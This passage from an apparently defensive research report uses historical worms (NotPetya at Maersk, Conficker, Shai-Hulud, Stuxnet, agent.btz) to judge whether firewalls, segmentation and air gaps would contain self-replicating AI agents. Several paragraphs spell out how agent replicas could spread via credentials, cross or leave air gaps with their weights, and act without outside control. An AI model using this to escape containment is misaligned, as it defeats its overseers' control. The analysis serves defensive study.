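The NHS figures do not, however, show how many of the two thirds of trusts that escaped did so because of a firewall. Some may have installed the patch. WannaCry may not have reached others before the researcher activated the kill switch, and might have reached them with another day. There is also little sign that the trusts that escaped had unusually good security, since Out-Law reported that no trust had passed NHS Digital's security audits before the attack. The figures do show that a fast worm can leave most organisations in a poorly defended sector untouched on its first day.

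The gap between trusts and GP practices may partly reflect size. If one computer in a thousand were both unpatched and reachable from the internet, a practice with 20 computers would have about a 2% chance of containing at least one such machine. A trust with 2,000 computers would have about an 86% chance, even if both organisations took equal care over each machine. These numbers are only illustrative, and practices may have differed from trusts in other ways. But a single failure rate for firewalls would be misleading, because a larger organisation gives a worm more possible ways in and one can be enough.

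There is also indirect evidence that defences have improved. Halstead and Righetti found that between 1998 and 2005 individual hackers regularly released worms that infected from thousands to tens of millions of systems. They write that better cybersecurity has since made this much harder, and that states have carried out the recent major attacks. Firewalls presumably stopped some of the worms that never spread. But defenders made other improvements over those two decades, including faster patching, so this evidence doesn't show how much firewalls contributed.

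The three later cases show more about how firewalls fail than about how often they do. Code Red attacked a service that firewalls let the public use, Slammer reached Davis-Besse through a line that bypassed the firewall, and the infected NHS organisations had not set their firewalls to block WannaCry. None of the accounts describes a firewall that failed to enforce a rule its owner had set. At Davis-Besse and in the NHS, patching would also have prevented the infection, so each infection required two lapses at once. A firewall gives some protection to an organisation that is behind on patching, as long as all outside traffic passes through the firewall and somebody keeps its rules up to date.

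Much of this should apply to AI agents. A firewall can block a connection whether a fixed program or a language model is attempting it, and an agent that came in over the consultant's line would have bypassed the firewall just as Slammer did. The servers that Palisade's agents attacked were in much the same position as the public web servers that Code Red infected, and a firewall that let the public use them would also have let the agents' first connection through.

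## Do internal boundaries stop a worm that is already inside?

Once a worm gets past the firewall, the damage depends on how far it can travel inside the organisation. In June 2017 NotPetya spread through some of the world's largest companies in minutes. Conficker appeared in November 2008 and stayed in office networks for years. Both worms could exploit Windows flaws that Microsoft had already patched, or use passwords to log in to machines.

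### NotPetya, 2017

NotPetya arrived in a software update. *NotPetya*, a Columbia University case study (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, 2021), traces it to hackers believed to work for Russian military intelligence. They had broken into Intellect Service, a Ukrainian software firm whose tax program, M.E.Doc, was used by about a million businesses in Ukraine. The hackers hid a backdoor in the program's updates, and customers' computers installed it.

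A customer's firewall had no reason to block the update, which came from the right supplier over an allowed path.

Once inside, the worm could spread using an exploit that hackers had stolen from the US National Security Agency and leaked, and that WannaCry had used a month earlier. It could also collect credentials from an infected machine's memory and use them to log in to other machines. Valid credentials worked even on machines that were patched against the exploit.

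NotPetya displayed a demand for payment, as ransomware does. Paying was useless, because nobody could recover the data it had encrypted.

### How it went through Maersk

The Danish company Maersk operated nearly a fifth of the world's shipping capacity. It used M.E.Doc on a computer in Odessa to file its Ukrainian taxes.

Adam Banks, Maersk's chief technology and information officer, explained at a 2019 conference why that one machine was enough. Computer Weekly's *NotPetya offers industry-wide lessons, says Maersk’s tech chief* reports that the company was about to move the server that ran M.E.Doc to the cloud. The day before the attack, a domain administrator logged on to inventory it, then logged off. A domain is a group of Windows computers that share one directory of users, and a domain administrator can normally log in to any of them. The first credential NotPetya stole at Maersk therefore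 gave it access to most of the company.

Banks said the worm infected 55,000 PCs and 7,000 servers within seven minutes, and then more or less ran out of machines. To reach that total from a single computer, the number of infections had to double about every 26 seconds on average. According to Steinberg and colleagues, Maersk's staff needed about two hours to disconnect the global network.

By Banks's count, the worm destroyed 49,000 laptops and about 3,500 of 6,200 servers. (His two totals for servers do not agree, so the figures are probably approximate.) None of Maersk's 1,200 applications could be used, and about 1,000 were permanently lost. Seventeen of its 76 ports stopped operating. Staff there switched to paper records and took orders through WhatsApp and Gmail.

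The recovery depended on luck. Maersk's team found backups for most individual servers, but not for the domain controllers, the roughly 150 machines that held the directory of users and controlled who could log in to what. Staff could restore one controller from another, but nobody had planned for losing all of them at once. After calling hundreds of IT staff around the world, the team found one intact controller in Ghana, where a power cut had disconnected the office from the network at the time of the attack. The office's connection was too slow to send the data, so an employee carried it to Nigeria and handed it to a colleague, who flew with it to Britain.

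Working from that copy, as many as 600 people at a time restored 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, though full recovery took nearly two months. Maersk's surviving controller was safe only because the attack could not reach it, and Banks concluded that a backup attached to the network is not safe, because a company has to assume that an attack will reach it too.

### Segmentation or credentials?

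People who have studied the Maersk case disagree about which missing defence mattered most.

Steinberg and colleagues conclude in their case study that the attack would have done much less damage if Maersk's machines had not all been on one network. Maersk's IT executives had warned of "insufficient network segmentation" before the attack, and this weakness let the worm spread from the Ukrainian office to the rest of the world.

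Banks thought credentials mattered more. He guessed that if nobody at Maersk had held permanent administrator rights, the worm would have hit 400 to 500 machines instead of 55,000, though he was describing a policy that Maersk had since begun to adopt. A Maersk insider whose account the Polish security site Sekurak quotes came to a similar view. The insider thought segmentation would have helped slow the spread, but that the fundamental failure was in managing privileged access, meaning the accounts with the most power.

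Accounts of Maersk's patching also conflict. Banks said the company had patched against the stolen exploit. Maersk likewise wrote in its *Interim Report for Q2 2017* (2017) that its Windows and antivirus updates had not been effective protection. But Steinberg and colleagues found that some servers had been running Windows 2000, which Microsoft no longer supported, and the insider thought patching would "absolutely have helped". A company with more than 60,000 machines could easily have patched most of them and missed some. But with a domain administrator's credential, the worm could log in to both patched and unpatched machines.

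The two explanations are compatible. Administrators have to manage machines in every segment, so the filters between segments usually let their connections through. A worm that holds an administrator's credential can use those connections too. Segmentation would therefore have limited NotPetya at Maersk only if the filters had also restricted where administrators could log in from, or if Maersk had given each segment its own administrators. Tighter control of credentials alone would not have been enough either, because the worm could still have used the exploit to spread between unpatched machines that could reach each other.

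### What NotPetya cost

The usual estimate of NotPetya's worldwide damage is $10 billion, a figure Steinberg and colleagues attribute to a White House assessment. Halstead and Righetti arrive at about the same number, but they call their evidence fragmentary and advise readers to treat their estimates as orders of magnitude.

A few large companies put figures on their own losses.

| Company | Estimated loss |
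|---|---|
| Merck (pharmaceuticals) | $870 million |
| FedEx, through its subsidiary TNT Express | $400 million |
| Maersk | $200–350 million |
| Mondelēz (snacks) | Nearly $190 million |

The range for Maersk reflects different dates and measures. Its 2017 interim report forecast a $200–300 million effect on results, while in 2019 Banks put lost revenue at $350 million. According to Steinberg and colleagues, some Maersk staff suspected that the company's public figure was too low.

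These four losses add up to at most about $1.8 billion, less than a fifth of the worldwide estimate. The rest would have to come from other victims and from businesses harmed indirectly, such as the trucking companies whose drivers waited outside Maersk's ports. The worldwide estimate could be far off without contradicting any company's accounts.

NotPetya could also have done more harm. Halstead and Righetti write that its designers meant to limit the damage to Ukraine, and estimate that a worst-case version could have done on the order of $100 billion in damage.

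### Parts of companies that escaped

Some companies lost only part of their networks to NotPetya. These cases are the closest thing to evidence that internal boundaries can limit such a worm, but the companies did not say exactly what protected the rest.

Maersk is one of them. The company wrote in its interim report that six of its nine businesses, including all its energy businesses, could operate normally. The attack affected only the three container-related businesses, whose systems connect with partners and with each other around the world. Maersk said it had closed down infected networks, but if the worm needed only seven minutes, people could hardly have closed them in time to save much. It seems more likely that something already separated the six businesses from the other three. That could have been a filter, a separate set of logins, or different computer systems.

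FedEx had a similar experience with TNT Express, which it had bought in May 2016. TNT used M.E.Doc because it operated in Ukraine. FedEx (2017) reported that the attack significantly affected TNT's operations worldwide but did not affect the systems or data of any other FedEx company. The two networks may not have been fully joined thirteen months after the purchase. If so, a boundary that remained from when the companies were separate stopped the worm, while TNT had no comparable boundary between its own offices.

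Microsoft created a boundary during the NotPetya attack by disconnecting all of Ukraine from its network. ITPro's *Microsoft cut off entirety of Ukraine from its network during NotPetya attacks* reports that the company's security chief, Bret Arsenault, learned at 4:13 a.m. that the worm had infected a supplier's device in Ukraine. Arsenault said the company had seconds to decide. It could act because its network had a point at which the country could be disconnected, and someone had the authority to order it. Arsenault called the decision a choice between bad and worse, and did not say whether the worm would otherwise have spread.

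Maersk later automated this kind of response, and its system now disconnects a device that behaves suspiciously before contacting the owner. Banks said that when Bad Rabbit, a variant of NotPetya, infected an employee's computer in Russia, it affected no other device on the network. He acknowledged that the circumstances were not identical, and Maersk had made other improvements by then, including tighter administrator rights. The result is encouraging, but one incident cannot show which change stopped the malware from spreading.

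Official advice is more confident. The US Department of Defense's *Segment Networks and Deploy* (2019) notes that worms have disrupted large areas of flat networks, and advises that fine-grained segmentation, combined with defences that can identify the application behind each connection, can contain such attacks. This advice is sound in principle, but the NotPetya cases support it only indirectly. In each case, the boundary that may have held surrounded a whole business or country, so none shows a filter between two departments stopping a worm.

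### Conficker, from 2008

Conficker was less destructive but provides better evidence about ordinary office networks. The most complete history is The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), which the US Department of Homeland Security commissioned.

On 23 October 2008, Microsoft released a patch for the flaw that Conficker would exploit. The worm appeared on 21 November, and by one estimate, 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009. Its first version mainly targeted other computers on the same internal network, so it spread quickly in companies that had many connected machines and were slow to patch them.

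A second version, released at the end of December, no longer depended on the flaw, because it could also guess the passwords that protected shared folders and copy itself to USB memory sticks. The sticks carried it to computers it would not otherwise have reached, including some inside the US government. A person who saved files to a stick before cleaning a computer could reinfect it by plugging the stick back in, and one employee's stick could reinfect a whole company.

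Nobody knows exactly how many computers Conficker infected. The security company F-Secure put the peak at 15 million. Other researchers thought that was too high, but nearly all agreed the peak was above five million. A year after the worm's release, estimates ranged from five to thirteen million computers at about six million internet addresses. The range is wide partly because a whole office can share one address, so researchers can't tell how many machines are infected by counting addresses.

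Microsoft (2012) reported in its Security Intelligence Report that Conficker was significantly more common on computers that belonged to a domain, as most office computers do, than on others. Microsoft still detected the worm on 1.7 million systems in the last quarter of 2011, although by then almost every antivirus program could detect it and its author had released no new version for more than two years.

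Microsoft's researchers attributed 92% of Conficker infections to weak or stolen passwords, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Confound it! Conficker continues to infect 1.7 million computers*. The worm tried a short, well-known list of passwords, and Microsoft gave "admin", "test" and "12345" as examples that still worked.

The 92% figure may partly reflect how often Conficker tried each method, rather than how often the method succeeded. Microsoft's chart for office computers counts infection attempts that its security software blocked, and a worm that guesses passwords may try the same machine many times.

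Even so, the other routes had narrowed. Qualys' *Microsoft SIR 2012* (2012) noted that the memory-stick route had almost disappeared in organisations. Windows had begun prompting users before running a program from a removable drive. Attacks through the original flaw had fallen to 12% on Windows XP. Microsoft could close both routes by changing Windows, but it couldn't choose its customers' passwords. The worm kept spreading through passwords, which each organisation had to secure for itself.

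A filter between segments would have done little to stop the worm from spreading inside a single office. Colleagues share folders on purpose, so the network has to let their computers connect, and the worm then only had to guess a password. A filter could have stopped it from spreading through shared folders between departments that had no reason to exchange files.

### Can a spread be reversed?

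Defenders managed to take Conficker away from its author, but they did not manage to remove it.

Each computer infected with Conficker tried to fetch new instructions from a list of 250 web addresses that changed every day. After researchers worked out how the worm generated the list, Microsoft, antivirus companies, academics and the organisations that manage internet addresses formed the Conficker Working Group, which registered or blocked the addresses before the worm's author could use them. The author responded with a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day, under the national domains of more than 100 countries. The group had less than three weeks to organise a response across all those countries, and it blocked most of the addresses.

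Nearly a million computers received the new version despite the group's block, and those computers could pass updates directly to each other without contacting any web address. In April 2009 the author released another update, which installed fake antivirus software on these computers to trick people into paying for it.

The Rendon Group interviewed fifteen members of the group. Nearly all said the group had kept the author from controlling the infected machines, and they considered the failure to clean those machines its biggest shortcoming. They were judging their own work, and the history raises other possible reasons why nothing worse happened. The publicity may have frightened the author off, or the author may not have tried very hard.

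Defenders who held the addresses still could not shut the worm down, because its author had used encryption to keep anyone who registered an address from taking over the machines that called it. The defenders had no stop message like the one at Xerox PARC, so somebody had to clean each computer separately.

Cleanup took years. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, found nearly a million machines still infected six years after defenders had cut them off from the worm's author. They calculated that the number of infected machines fell by about 37% a year in the typical country. At that rate, it takes about a year and a half to halve the number and about five years to reduce it by 90%.

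Even this decline may have had little to do with deliberate effort. Several countries, including Germany and Australia, had set up national centres to help people clean their computers. The researchers found no evidence that these leading efforts had worked, which they called "surprising, and disappointing" (The Register, 2015). They suggested that some of the decline might come from people buying new computers or upgrading Windows. Countries with less developed technology or more unlicensed software tended to fare differently from the rest, whatever their national centres did.

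Progress has been slow partly because a worm that no one controls causes its host little trouble. According to Asghari and colleagues, some internet providers may have decided that Conficker was no longer enough of a threat to justify cleaning it up. But a machine that still has Conficker is also open to other attacks. CIO's *Cleaning up botnets takes years, if ever, to complete* cites the researchers' finding that up to 10% of the computers infected with a newer program, Gameover Zeus, also had Conficker. As late as March 2016, the security company Check Point found that Conficker accounted for 20% of the attacks its systems recognised, according to eWeek's *Venerable Conficker Worm Survives on Obsolete Legacy Systems*.

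Conficker needed outside contact to receive orders but not to spread, so blocking that contact stopped only the orders. The closest parallel among AI agents is a self-contained replica. Defenders who cut it off from whoever released it would still have to find and clean every machine. However, a program that occupies a powerful graphics processor would be harder for the owner to overlook than one that hardly slows the computer down. With a dependent replica, blocking the calls to its model would also stop the spread.

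### Worms that spread through software packages

NotPetya showed what could travel in one supplier's update. In September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud used the same kind of path to reproduce.

Programmers usually build their programs partly from ready-made pieces of code, called packages, which they download from a public registry. The largest registry for JavaScript is npm. A package's owner can publish a new version at any time, and other people's computers often install it automatically.

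Shai-Hulud started when attackers emailed a developer a fake npm security alert and tricked the developer into revealing credentials, according to the security company Trend Micro. The worm then searched the machines it reached for more credentials, including keys to cloud services. CNCF TAG Security's *Shai-Hulud Self-Replicating Worm* describes how it used what it found to publish infected versions of other packages that the victim was allowed to change. People who installed those versions became infected too, and the worm spread further if they published packages of their own. By 23 September it had compromised more than 500 packages, according to CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025).

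Shai-Hulud crossed two boundaries without breaking either. Software companies have to let their computers download from npm, so their firewalls let the infected packages in. npm accepted the infected versions because they were uploaded with the package owner's valid credentials. The worm also spread through downloads rather than by scanning the network for victims, so the scan detectors that Weaver, Staniford and Paxson designed in 2004 would have had no scans to detect.

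Every copy in this outbreak had to pass through one registry, npm, a weak point that Conficker did not have. Removing the infected packages from npm cut off the supply to everyone at once. npm then tightened its publishing rules, including by requiring two-factor authentication when developers publish from their own machines.

In Krebs on Security's *Self-Replicating Worm Hits 180+ Software* (2025), Nicholas Weaver, one of the researchers behind the 2004 work, called for explicit human consent to every new version of every package, confirmed by a method that a fake website cannot capture. Weaver said this would "effectively throttle these attacks before they can spread". A stolen key could still expose one developer's data, but the worm could not use it to publish, which should keep an outbreak below the epidemic threshold. However, companies could no longer publish updates fully automatically,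 as many now do.

Removing the packages did not end the danger for good. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, described a later wave that ran on virtually every build server that processed an infected package. Build servers assemble a company's software from its parts, and the worm ran early in that process, before some code scanners could examine it. Removing packages also does nothing about credentials the attackers have already copied, which their owners have to cancel one by one.

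### What an internal boundary has to restrict

A segmented network's traffic rules determine which machines can connect to each other. In these outbreaks, what a worm could do after connecting mattered at least as much.

Suppose a company has 1,000 computers in 20 segments of 50, and its filters block everything between segments except administrators' connections. If one administrator account works on every computer, a worm that steals its credential can reach all 1,000 despite the filters. With the same filters but a separate administrator account for each segment, the theft of one credential exposes 50 computers.

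Attackers know how much such accounts are worth. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Detecting and mitigating Active Directory compromises* warns that intruders who attack a Windows network's user directory first try to gain more privileges and take control of the domain. Limiting how long a credential works also helps. In the payments industry, where Banks had previously worked, nobody held administrator rights permanently. Employees had to request them for a particular task, and the rights lapsed after a limited time. Under that rule, the credential left behind by the inventory at Maersk might have stopped working before NotPetya arrived.

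A company usually can't close its allowed paths, but it can limit what a worm can reach after coming through one. The computer that ran M.E.Doc had to receive updates from its supplier and send tax returns to the Ukrainian authorities. It probably had little reason to connect to port terminals on other continents. If the network had allowed that computer only the connections it needed, the infected update would still have arrived, but the worm could have logged in to far fewer machines.

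None of these measures was new in 2017. Maersk's IT staff had planned and budgeted for a security redesign of the global network before the attack. According to Steinberg and colleagues, the company never carried it out, because the improvements did not count towards its IT executives' pay. The insider Sekurak quotes had spent two years pressing for better control of privileged accounts. Forecasts of how well internal boundaries will contain AI agents should therefore start from companies' actual networks, many of which are more open than the companies' own specialists recommend.

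Credentials also affect who could start such an outbreak. Halstead and Righetti argue that the main obstacle to another NotPetya is developing an exploit as powerful as the one stolen from the National Security Agency. Shai-Hulud spread through hundreds of packages without such an exploit, using keys that developers had left on their machines. It did far less damage than NotPetya, so their argument may still hold for the most destructive worms. But the AI agent that Guan and colleagues tested also reused the passwords it found. If one password opens every machine on a network that relies on patching and traffic filters, an agent could spread through it without discovering a new flaw.

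## Does an air gap hold?

Firewalls and internal filters have to let some connections through, and worms have repeatedly used them. An air gap removes those connections, but people still carry files and equipment across it, and malware has crossed with them. The two best-documented cases date from the late 2000s. Stuxnet, an unusually sophisticated worm, attacked a uranium enrichment plant in Iran. Agent.btz, a much simpler worm, got into classified American military networks.

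### Stuxnet

Stuxnet targeted the plant at Natanz. The worm searched for computers with the Siemens software that engineers use to program industrial controllers, which operate equipment such as valves and motors. It then altered the controllers' programs to wear out the plant's centrifuges early, and hid the changes.

According to the *Stuxnet Dossier*, an analysis by the security company Symantec, engineers often program such controllers from computers that aren't connected to the internet or even to the plant's own network. The worm could reach those computers only if somebody carried it to them.

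The earliest known version of Stuxnet was circulating by November 2007 and spread only through project files for the Siemens software (McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, *Stuxnet 0.5*). A version from 2009 could also copy itself over local networks and through USB sticks. Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) suggests that the attackers may have lost direct access to the people who worked on the plant's equipment, and so needed a program that could reach them through other people.

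Each copy of Stuxnet recorded the computers it had passed through. Symantec used 3,280 copies to trace about 12,000 infections back to ten initial ones, which took place between June 2009 and May 2010 at five organisations with operations in Iran. Three of the ten began when someone plugged a single USB stick into three computers. Virus Bulletin's *Stuxnet infected Natanz plant via carefully selected targets* (2014) reports that all these infections began outside Natanz. Kaspersky, another security company, later named the five organisations, which all had close links to Iran's nuclear programme.

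Langner thinks contractors carried the worm in without knowing it. Their security was weaker than the plant's, but they were allowed to bring in laptops and USB sticks and connect them to its most critical systems.

Less evidence supports this last step than the earlier ones. Symantec describes its account of how the attack might have unfolded as speculation based on the worm's features. Langner (2011) had no access to Symantec's infection data but found the company's analysis plausible.

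By the end of September 2010, Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, about 60% of them in Iran and the rest in more than 150 other countries. The count includes only computers that could contact the attackers' servers, so it leaves out any behind an air gap.

Stuxnet more likely spread this widely through contractors, who took it to their other clients, than through an engineer who connected a laptop to an infected controller at Natanz. Langner rejects the popular laptop explanation because an infected controller held only the sabotage code, not the part of the worm that spread. Stuxnet never tried random internet addresses, but it could still reach other continents because some companies' supposedly local networks extended there through private connections over the internet.

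Langner's argument doesn't rule out that an ordinary computer at Natanz infected a USB stick that someone took home. But the infection histories suggest that the infections started outside the plant. So although Stuxnet is good evidence that a worm can get into an isolated site, it is poor evidence that a worm can get out.

### What the attackers lost by crossing

A worm has to cross an air gap only once to get into an isolated network. After that, its author needs a way to send commands in to steer it and a way to get data out to learn what it has found.

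Computers infected with Stuxnet could contact the attackers' servers if they had internet access, and copies of the worm on the same local network could pass updates to each other. However, Symantec notes that the attackers built everything needed for the sabotage into the worm itself, since the target computer was unlikely to have an outside connection.

In August 2010 Iran's national telecommunications provider blocked traffic to the servers. Symantec saw reports of new Iranian infections stop on 22 August and attributed this to the block rather than to a real decline in infections. Langner writes that the attackers had then lost all online control, and that even before the block they had no technical way to call off the attack on controllers already infected.

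Without control of the worm, the attackers had to know the plant's equipment in detail beforehand, and Langner argues that they must have tested the worm on a working set of centrifuges filled with real uranium gas. He estimates that the campaign set Iran's programme back by two years, but also writes that no information exists on how many controllers the worm infected. The air gap didn't stop this attack, though it may have made it too expensive for most attackers.

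### A control network built to best practice

In *How Stuxnet Spreads*, Byres, Ginter and Langill (2011) asked whether a well-run industrial site would have kept the worm out. Their hypothetical site followed all of Siemens's security guidance and had several layers of network between the office computers and the controllers, with firewalls between the layers. They traced on paper how Stuxnet could get from an unimportant office computer to the controllers, and found many routes. They expected that they had missed others.

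Their site did not have an air gap. Byres and colleagues called it "unrealistic" to assume one between a company's control systems and its business network, because the two have to exchange information for the company to work. They wrote that senior managers at many firms wrongly believed that their control systems were completely isolated or that a firewall was just as good. The staff at Davis-Besse had similarly overestimated their firewall.

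After Stuxnet, some companies banned USB sticks from their control rooms. Byres and colleagues called a defence that concentrates on one path flawed, since an infected CD could also have carried the worm in. A ban can even increase the risk if it leads technicians to plug in a laptop instead. When a network switch on the factory floor fails, a technician needs its logs, and collecting them on a USB stick is much safer than connecting a laptop.

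They concluded that companies probably couldn't prevent infection completely and should put more effort into limiting how far it spreads. They thought that dividing networks into zones would have significantly reduced the number of infected computers in Iran, which they put at 60,000. They also wanted companies to protect safety systems most carefully, because a plant can survive infected office computers more easily than an infected safety system.

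The study was a paper exercise about an imagined site, with no testing. Byres was also chief technology officer of a security company, and the recommendations include more advanced firewalls. Most importantly, several of the routes ran over network connections that a real air gap would have removed. The study is therefore better evidence about sites that people call isolated but that still have network connections than about sites with a real air gap.

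Langner was more dismissive of air gaps. He listed the emphasis on them after Stuxnet among the responses that showed "a failure to understand how the attack actually worked". A contractor allowed to connect a laptop inside the plant would cross a real air gap as easily as a nominal one.

### Agent.btz

The US military's classified networks were closer to true isolation. William Lynn, then the deputy secretary of defense, said at the Council on Foreign Relations' *Foreign Affairs LIVE* that before 2008 "we did not think our classified networks could be penetrated."

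In the official account, given by Lynn (2010) in *Defending a New Domain*, someone at a base in the Middle East plugged an infected flash drive into a military laptop, and the program on it spread through classified and unclassified systems. Nakashima (2011), in *Cyber-intruder sparks massive federal response — and debate over dealing with threats*, interviewed two dozen current and former officials and others who knew about the operation. They thought it likely that someone in Afghanistan had used a drive at an internet cafe and then in a classified machine. Investigators collected thousands of drives but never identified the one that started the infection.

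In October 2008, analysts at the National Security Agency noticed a program called agent.btz on a classified network, trying to signal its creator. By then it had reached the separate networks for secret and top-secret material. Any removable drive used in an infected computer picked up a copy, and troops used these drives constantly. Within a day of briefing the government's leaders, the analysts had found a way to make the worm go dormant by answering its signals, and they tested it successfully on a server. Staff still had to take infected computers offline and clean them one at a time.

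In November the Pentagon banned the drives worldwide. Many officers objected because they relied on the drives for combat imagery and reports. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon computer networks attacked* reported that defence officials called the ban drastic. New infections subsided in early 2009. The ban probably helped, though the cleaning was going on at the same time.

Removing the worm took nearly fourteen months, according to *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* (Shachtman, 2010). The work was difficult partly because the military did not know its own networks. General Kevin Chilton, who led US Strategic Command, asked how many computers they contained and still had no answer after more than a month.

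The air gap failed to keep agent.btz out of the classified networks but, on the available evidence, may well have stopped it from sending information out. Those networks had only minimal links to the internet, and officials told Nakashima that no evidence had emerged of the worm reaching its controller or delivering any documents. However, an officer told Shachtman it was unclear whether anything had got out.

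People also disagree about who was responsible. Lynn wrote that a foreign intelligence agency had put the code on the drive. Some who worked on the clean-up doubted this, because agent.btz was a variant of a three-year-old worm that Symantec had rated a very low risk. It had also circulated on civilian computers for months. If the doubters are right, a fairly ordinary worm got into top-secret networks more or less by accident, and crossing an air gap does not always take a state's resources.

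### Malware built to cross air gaps

The security company ESET (2021) compared every publicly known set of malicious programs built to attack isolated networks. It found 17 spanning about fifteen years, including four that came to light in the first half of 2020. All used USB drives to move data across the air gap.

Most of the 17 programs used two infected computers, one connected to the internet and one isolated, with a USB drive carried between them. In the rarer cases with no connected computer, ESET inferred that the attackers had an operator or collaborator on site. About half of the 17 could only send information out. The attackers could not update those programs or give them new instructions, so each one carried out fixed tasks, usually finding and copying documents. Programs that could receive commands got them only when somebody carried the drive across.

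ESET found no confirmed case of malware crossing an air gap through a covert physical signal, such as radio emissions or sound. Researchers keep demonstrating such methods. The most recent uses changes in USB power (Ahmed, 2026, *SPECTER Attack Uses USB Power Signals to Leak Data From Air-Gapped PCs*), but the demonstration assumed that the computer was already compromised. ESET advised organisations to deal with USB drives first.

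The survey attributes all 17 to advanced groups of the kind that states usually run. This conflicts with the doubts Shachtman reported about agent.btz, one of the 17. The definition may also have affected the result, because ESET counted only malware with a hidden way of communicating across the gap. That excludes an ordinary worm that crossed on a USB stick and never reported back.

No one can tell how many cases are missing, either. Security companies find new malware largely through reports that their products send back over the internet, and isolated computers can't send those reports. Several of the 17 had been active for years before anyone exposed them.

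### More recent cases

Later crossings followed the same pattern. TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack* describes ESET's findings on GoldenJackal, an espionage group that used USB drives to steal information from European governments' isolated systems on at least three occasions.

Approved equipment is not necessarily safe either. Palo Alto Networks Unit 42's *Tick Group Weaponized Secure USB Drives to Target Air-Gapped Critical Systems* reports that an espionage group targeted a type of secure USB drive made by a South Korean defence company. An organisation that allowed only this type of drive would still have been allowing the one the attackers targeted.

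In the newest public case, Japan's army received eight USB drives during earthquake relief work in March 2024, according to Newsweek's *Fake USB Sticks Spread China-Linked Virus in Japan’s Army* (2026), which cites the newspaper Nikkei. Six carried malware previously linked to a Chinese hacker group. The drives had been connected to more than 50 computers, nearly half of which handled classified data such as unit movements. Nobody noticed the malware until February 2025, when a soldier complained that a computer was slow.

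The army's rules required staff to scan outside drives on receipt and again during use. The Russian news report *Вирус из Китая проник в закрытую систему японской армии через обычный USB-накопитель* (Antipov, 2026) blames the army for breaking its own security rules. Such rules give little protection if staff skip them in emergencies, when unfamiliar equipment is most likely to arrive.

### How much protection an air gap gives

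The case for air gaps is that crossing one is slow, because somebody has to carry something across. Nothing has spread between isolated networks at anything like the speed of Code Red, and even attackers who got in usually had little or no control afterwards.

A working system can't stay completely closed, because updates and data have to get in and results have to get out. *Air-Gapped* (Nguyen, 2026) describes a shift towards treating isolation as an objective that an organisation has to keep working at, rather than a fixed condition.

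The protection an air gap gives depends heavily on how much traffic crosses it. If an isolated network takes in ten USB sticks a month and one stick in 200 carries a worm able to infect it, the chance that at least one infected stick gets in over a year is about 45%. Scanning that catches nine infected sticks out of ten would lower the chance to about 6%, and also halving the number of sticks would lower it to about 3%. These figures are illustrative and treat each stick as a separate risk. Real risks can be more concentrated, as when the Japanese army's six infected drives arrived together.

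An air gap can also make an infection last longer. The malware in Japan went unnoticed for nearly a year, and agent.btz took more than a year to remove. ESET researcher Alexis Dorais-Joncas said that isolation adds protection, but that attackers can still exploit outdated systems and employees' poor habits. An organisation that trusts its air gap may be slow to patch the isolated computers or check them for intruders.

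### AI agents and air gaps

Neither of the 2026 replication experiments included an air gap, so any judgement about agents rests on these older cases and on what an agent needs in order to run.

A dependent replica, which relies on a model running elsewhere, could arrive on a USB stick like any worm, but it could do little unless the isolated network already ran a model it could reach. An air gap is therefore a stronger barrier to this kind of replica than it was to Stuxnet, which carried everything it needed.

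A self-contained replica would have to bring its weights, and the isolated network would need a computer powerful enough to run them. Some USB sticks can hold the 119-gigabyte file from Palisade's experiment, but copying it at 100 megabytes a second would take about twenty minutes, and the owner might well notice that the stick was full. An organisation could limit the size of files that cross its air gap, although this would not have stopped Stuxnet or agent.btz, which were much smaller. The limit would be harder to keep at a site that brings in AI models for its own use, because a file of this size would look normal there.

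If a self-contained replica did get in, losing contact with the outside would limit it less than it limited most earlier malware. Stuxnet's developers had to study the plant and settle every step before the worm arrived, and half of the programs in ESET's survey could only carry out fixed tasks. An agent with its own model could examine the network and decide what to do. That might reduce the considerable effort of planning an attack without remote control, which has probably deterred many attackers.

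An air gap can also keep an agent in. Here the record is less reassuring than agent.btz alone would suggest, because all 17 programs ESET studied had a way to move data out on USB drives. These programs mostly stole documents, which are far smaller than a capable model's weights. In either direction, the isolation would have to cover every file, drive and laptop that crosses, including those that belong to contractors and those already approved.

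## How complete and how fast must containment be?

In the cases so far, worms got through every kind of boundary at least occasionally. The harm then depends on how quickly a worm spreads and how soon somebody stops it. Researchers estimate both with a simple model from epidemiology.

### A simple model of an outbreak

The model follows one quantity, *i*, which is the share of vulnerable machines that have the worm. Moore and colleagues write its growth as

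di/dt = βi(1 − i)

The left side is the rate at which the infected share rises. On the right, β is the contact rate, the average number of vulnerable machines that one infected machine reaches per unit of time. Some of these machines are already infected, and multiplying by (1 − i) leaves them out.

At the start almost no machine has the worm, so (1 − i) is close to one and growth is roughly βi. The more machines the worm has infected, the faster it infects others, so the number grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. Growth slows only when many of the machines the worm reaches already have it.

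For a worm that tries random addresses, β is the number of attempts it makes in a given time multiplied by the share of addresses that belong to vulnerable machines. Moore and colleagues simulated a worm like Code Red that tried ten addresses a second. About 360,000 of the internet's 4.3 billion possible addresses were vulnerable, so β was about three an hour, and infections doubled about every 14 minutes. Halving the number of vulnerable machines would slow this worm as much as halving its rate of attempts.

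Individual outbreaks can differ a lot from the average. After four hours, the simulated worm had infected 55% of vulnerable machines on average, and no more than 80% in 95 out of 100 runs. A worm that happens to find several victims in its first minutes keeps that lead. The model takes only about 24 minutes to go from 55% to 80%, so even a short lead can produce a large difference. Moore and colleagues based their later results on the 95th percentile because a defence designed for the average outbreak would often fail.

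The simulated worm probably spread faster than Code Red did. With these values, the model peaks at about 4,500 new infections a minute, while Code Red peaked at about 2,000. The time limits that follow may therefore be stricter than Code Red required.

### How fast filters must act

Moore and colleagues varied the reaction time, the blocking strategy and which networks took part. Reaction time covered detecting the worm, passing on the warning and switching on the block. They counted containment as fully effective if the worm infected no more than 1% of vulnerable machines in 24 hours. They considered 24 hours a low estimate of the time specialists need to produce and install a remedy.

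"Internet Quarantine" compared two strategies for containing a worm. Address blocking discards all traffic from machines known to be infected. Content filtering discards any traffic containing a pattern typical of the worm, whichever machine sent it. If every machine on the internet took part, address blocking worked with a reaction time of up to about 20 minutes, and content filtering with up to about two hours.

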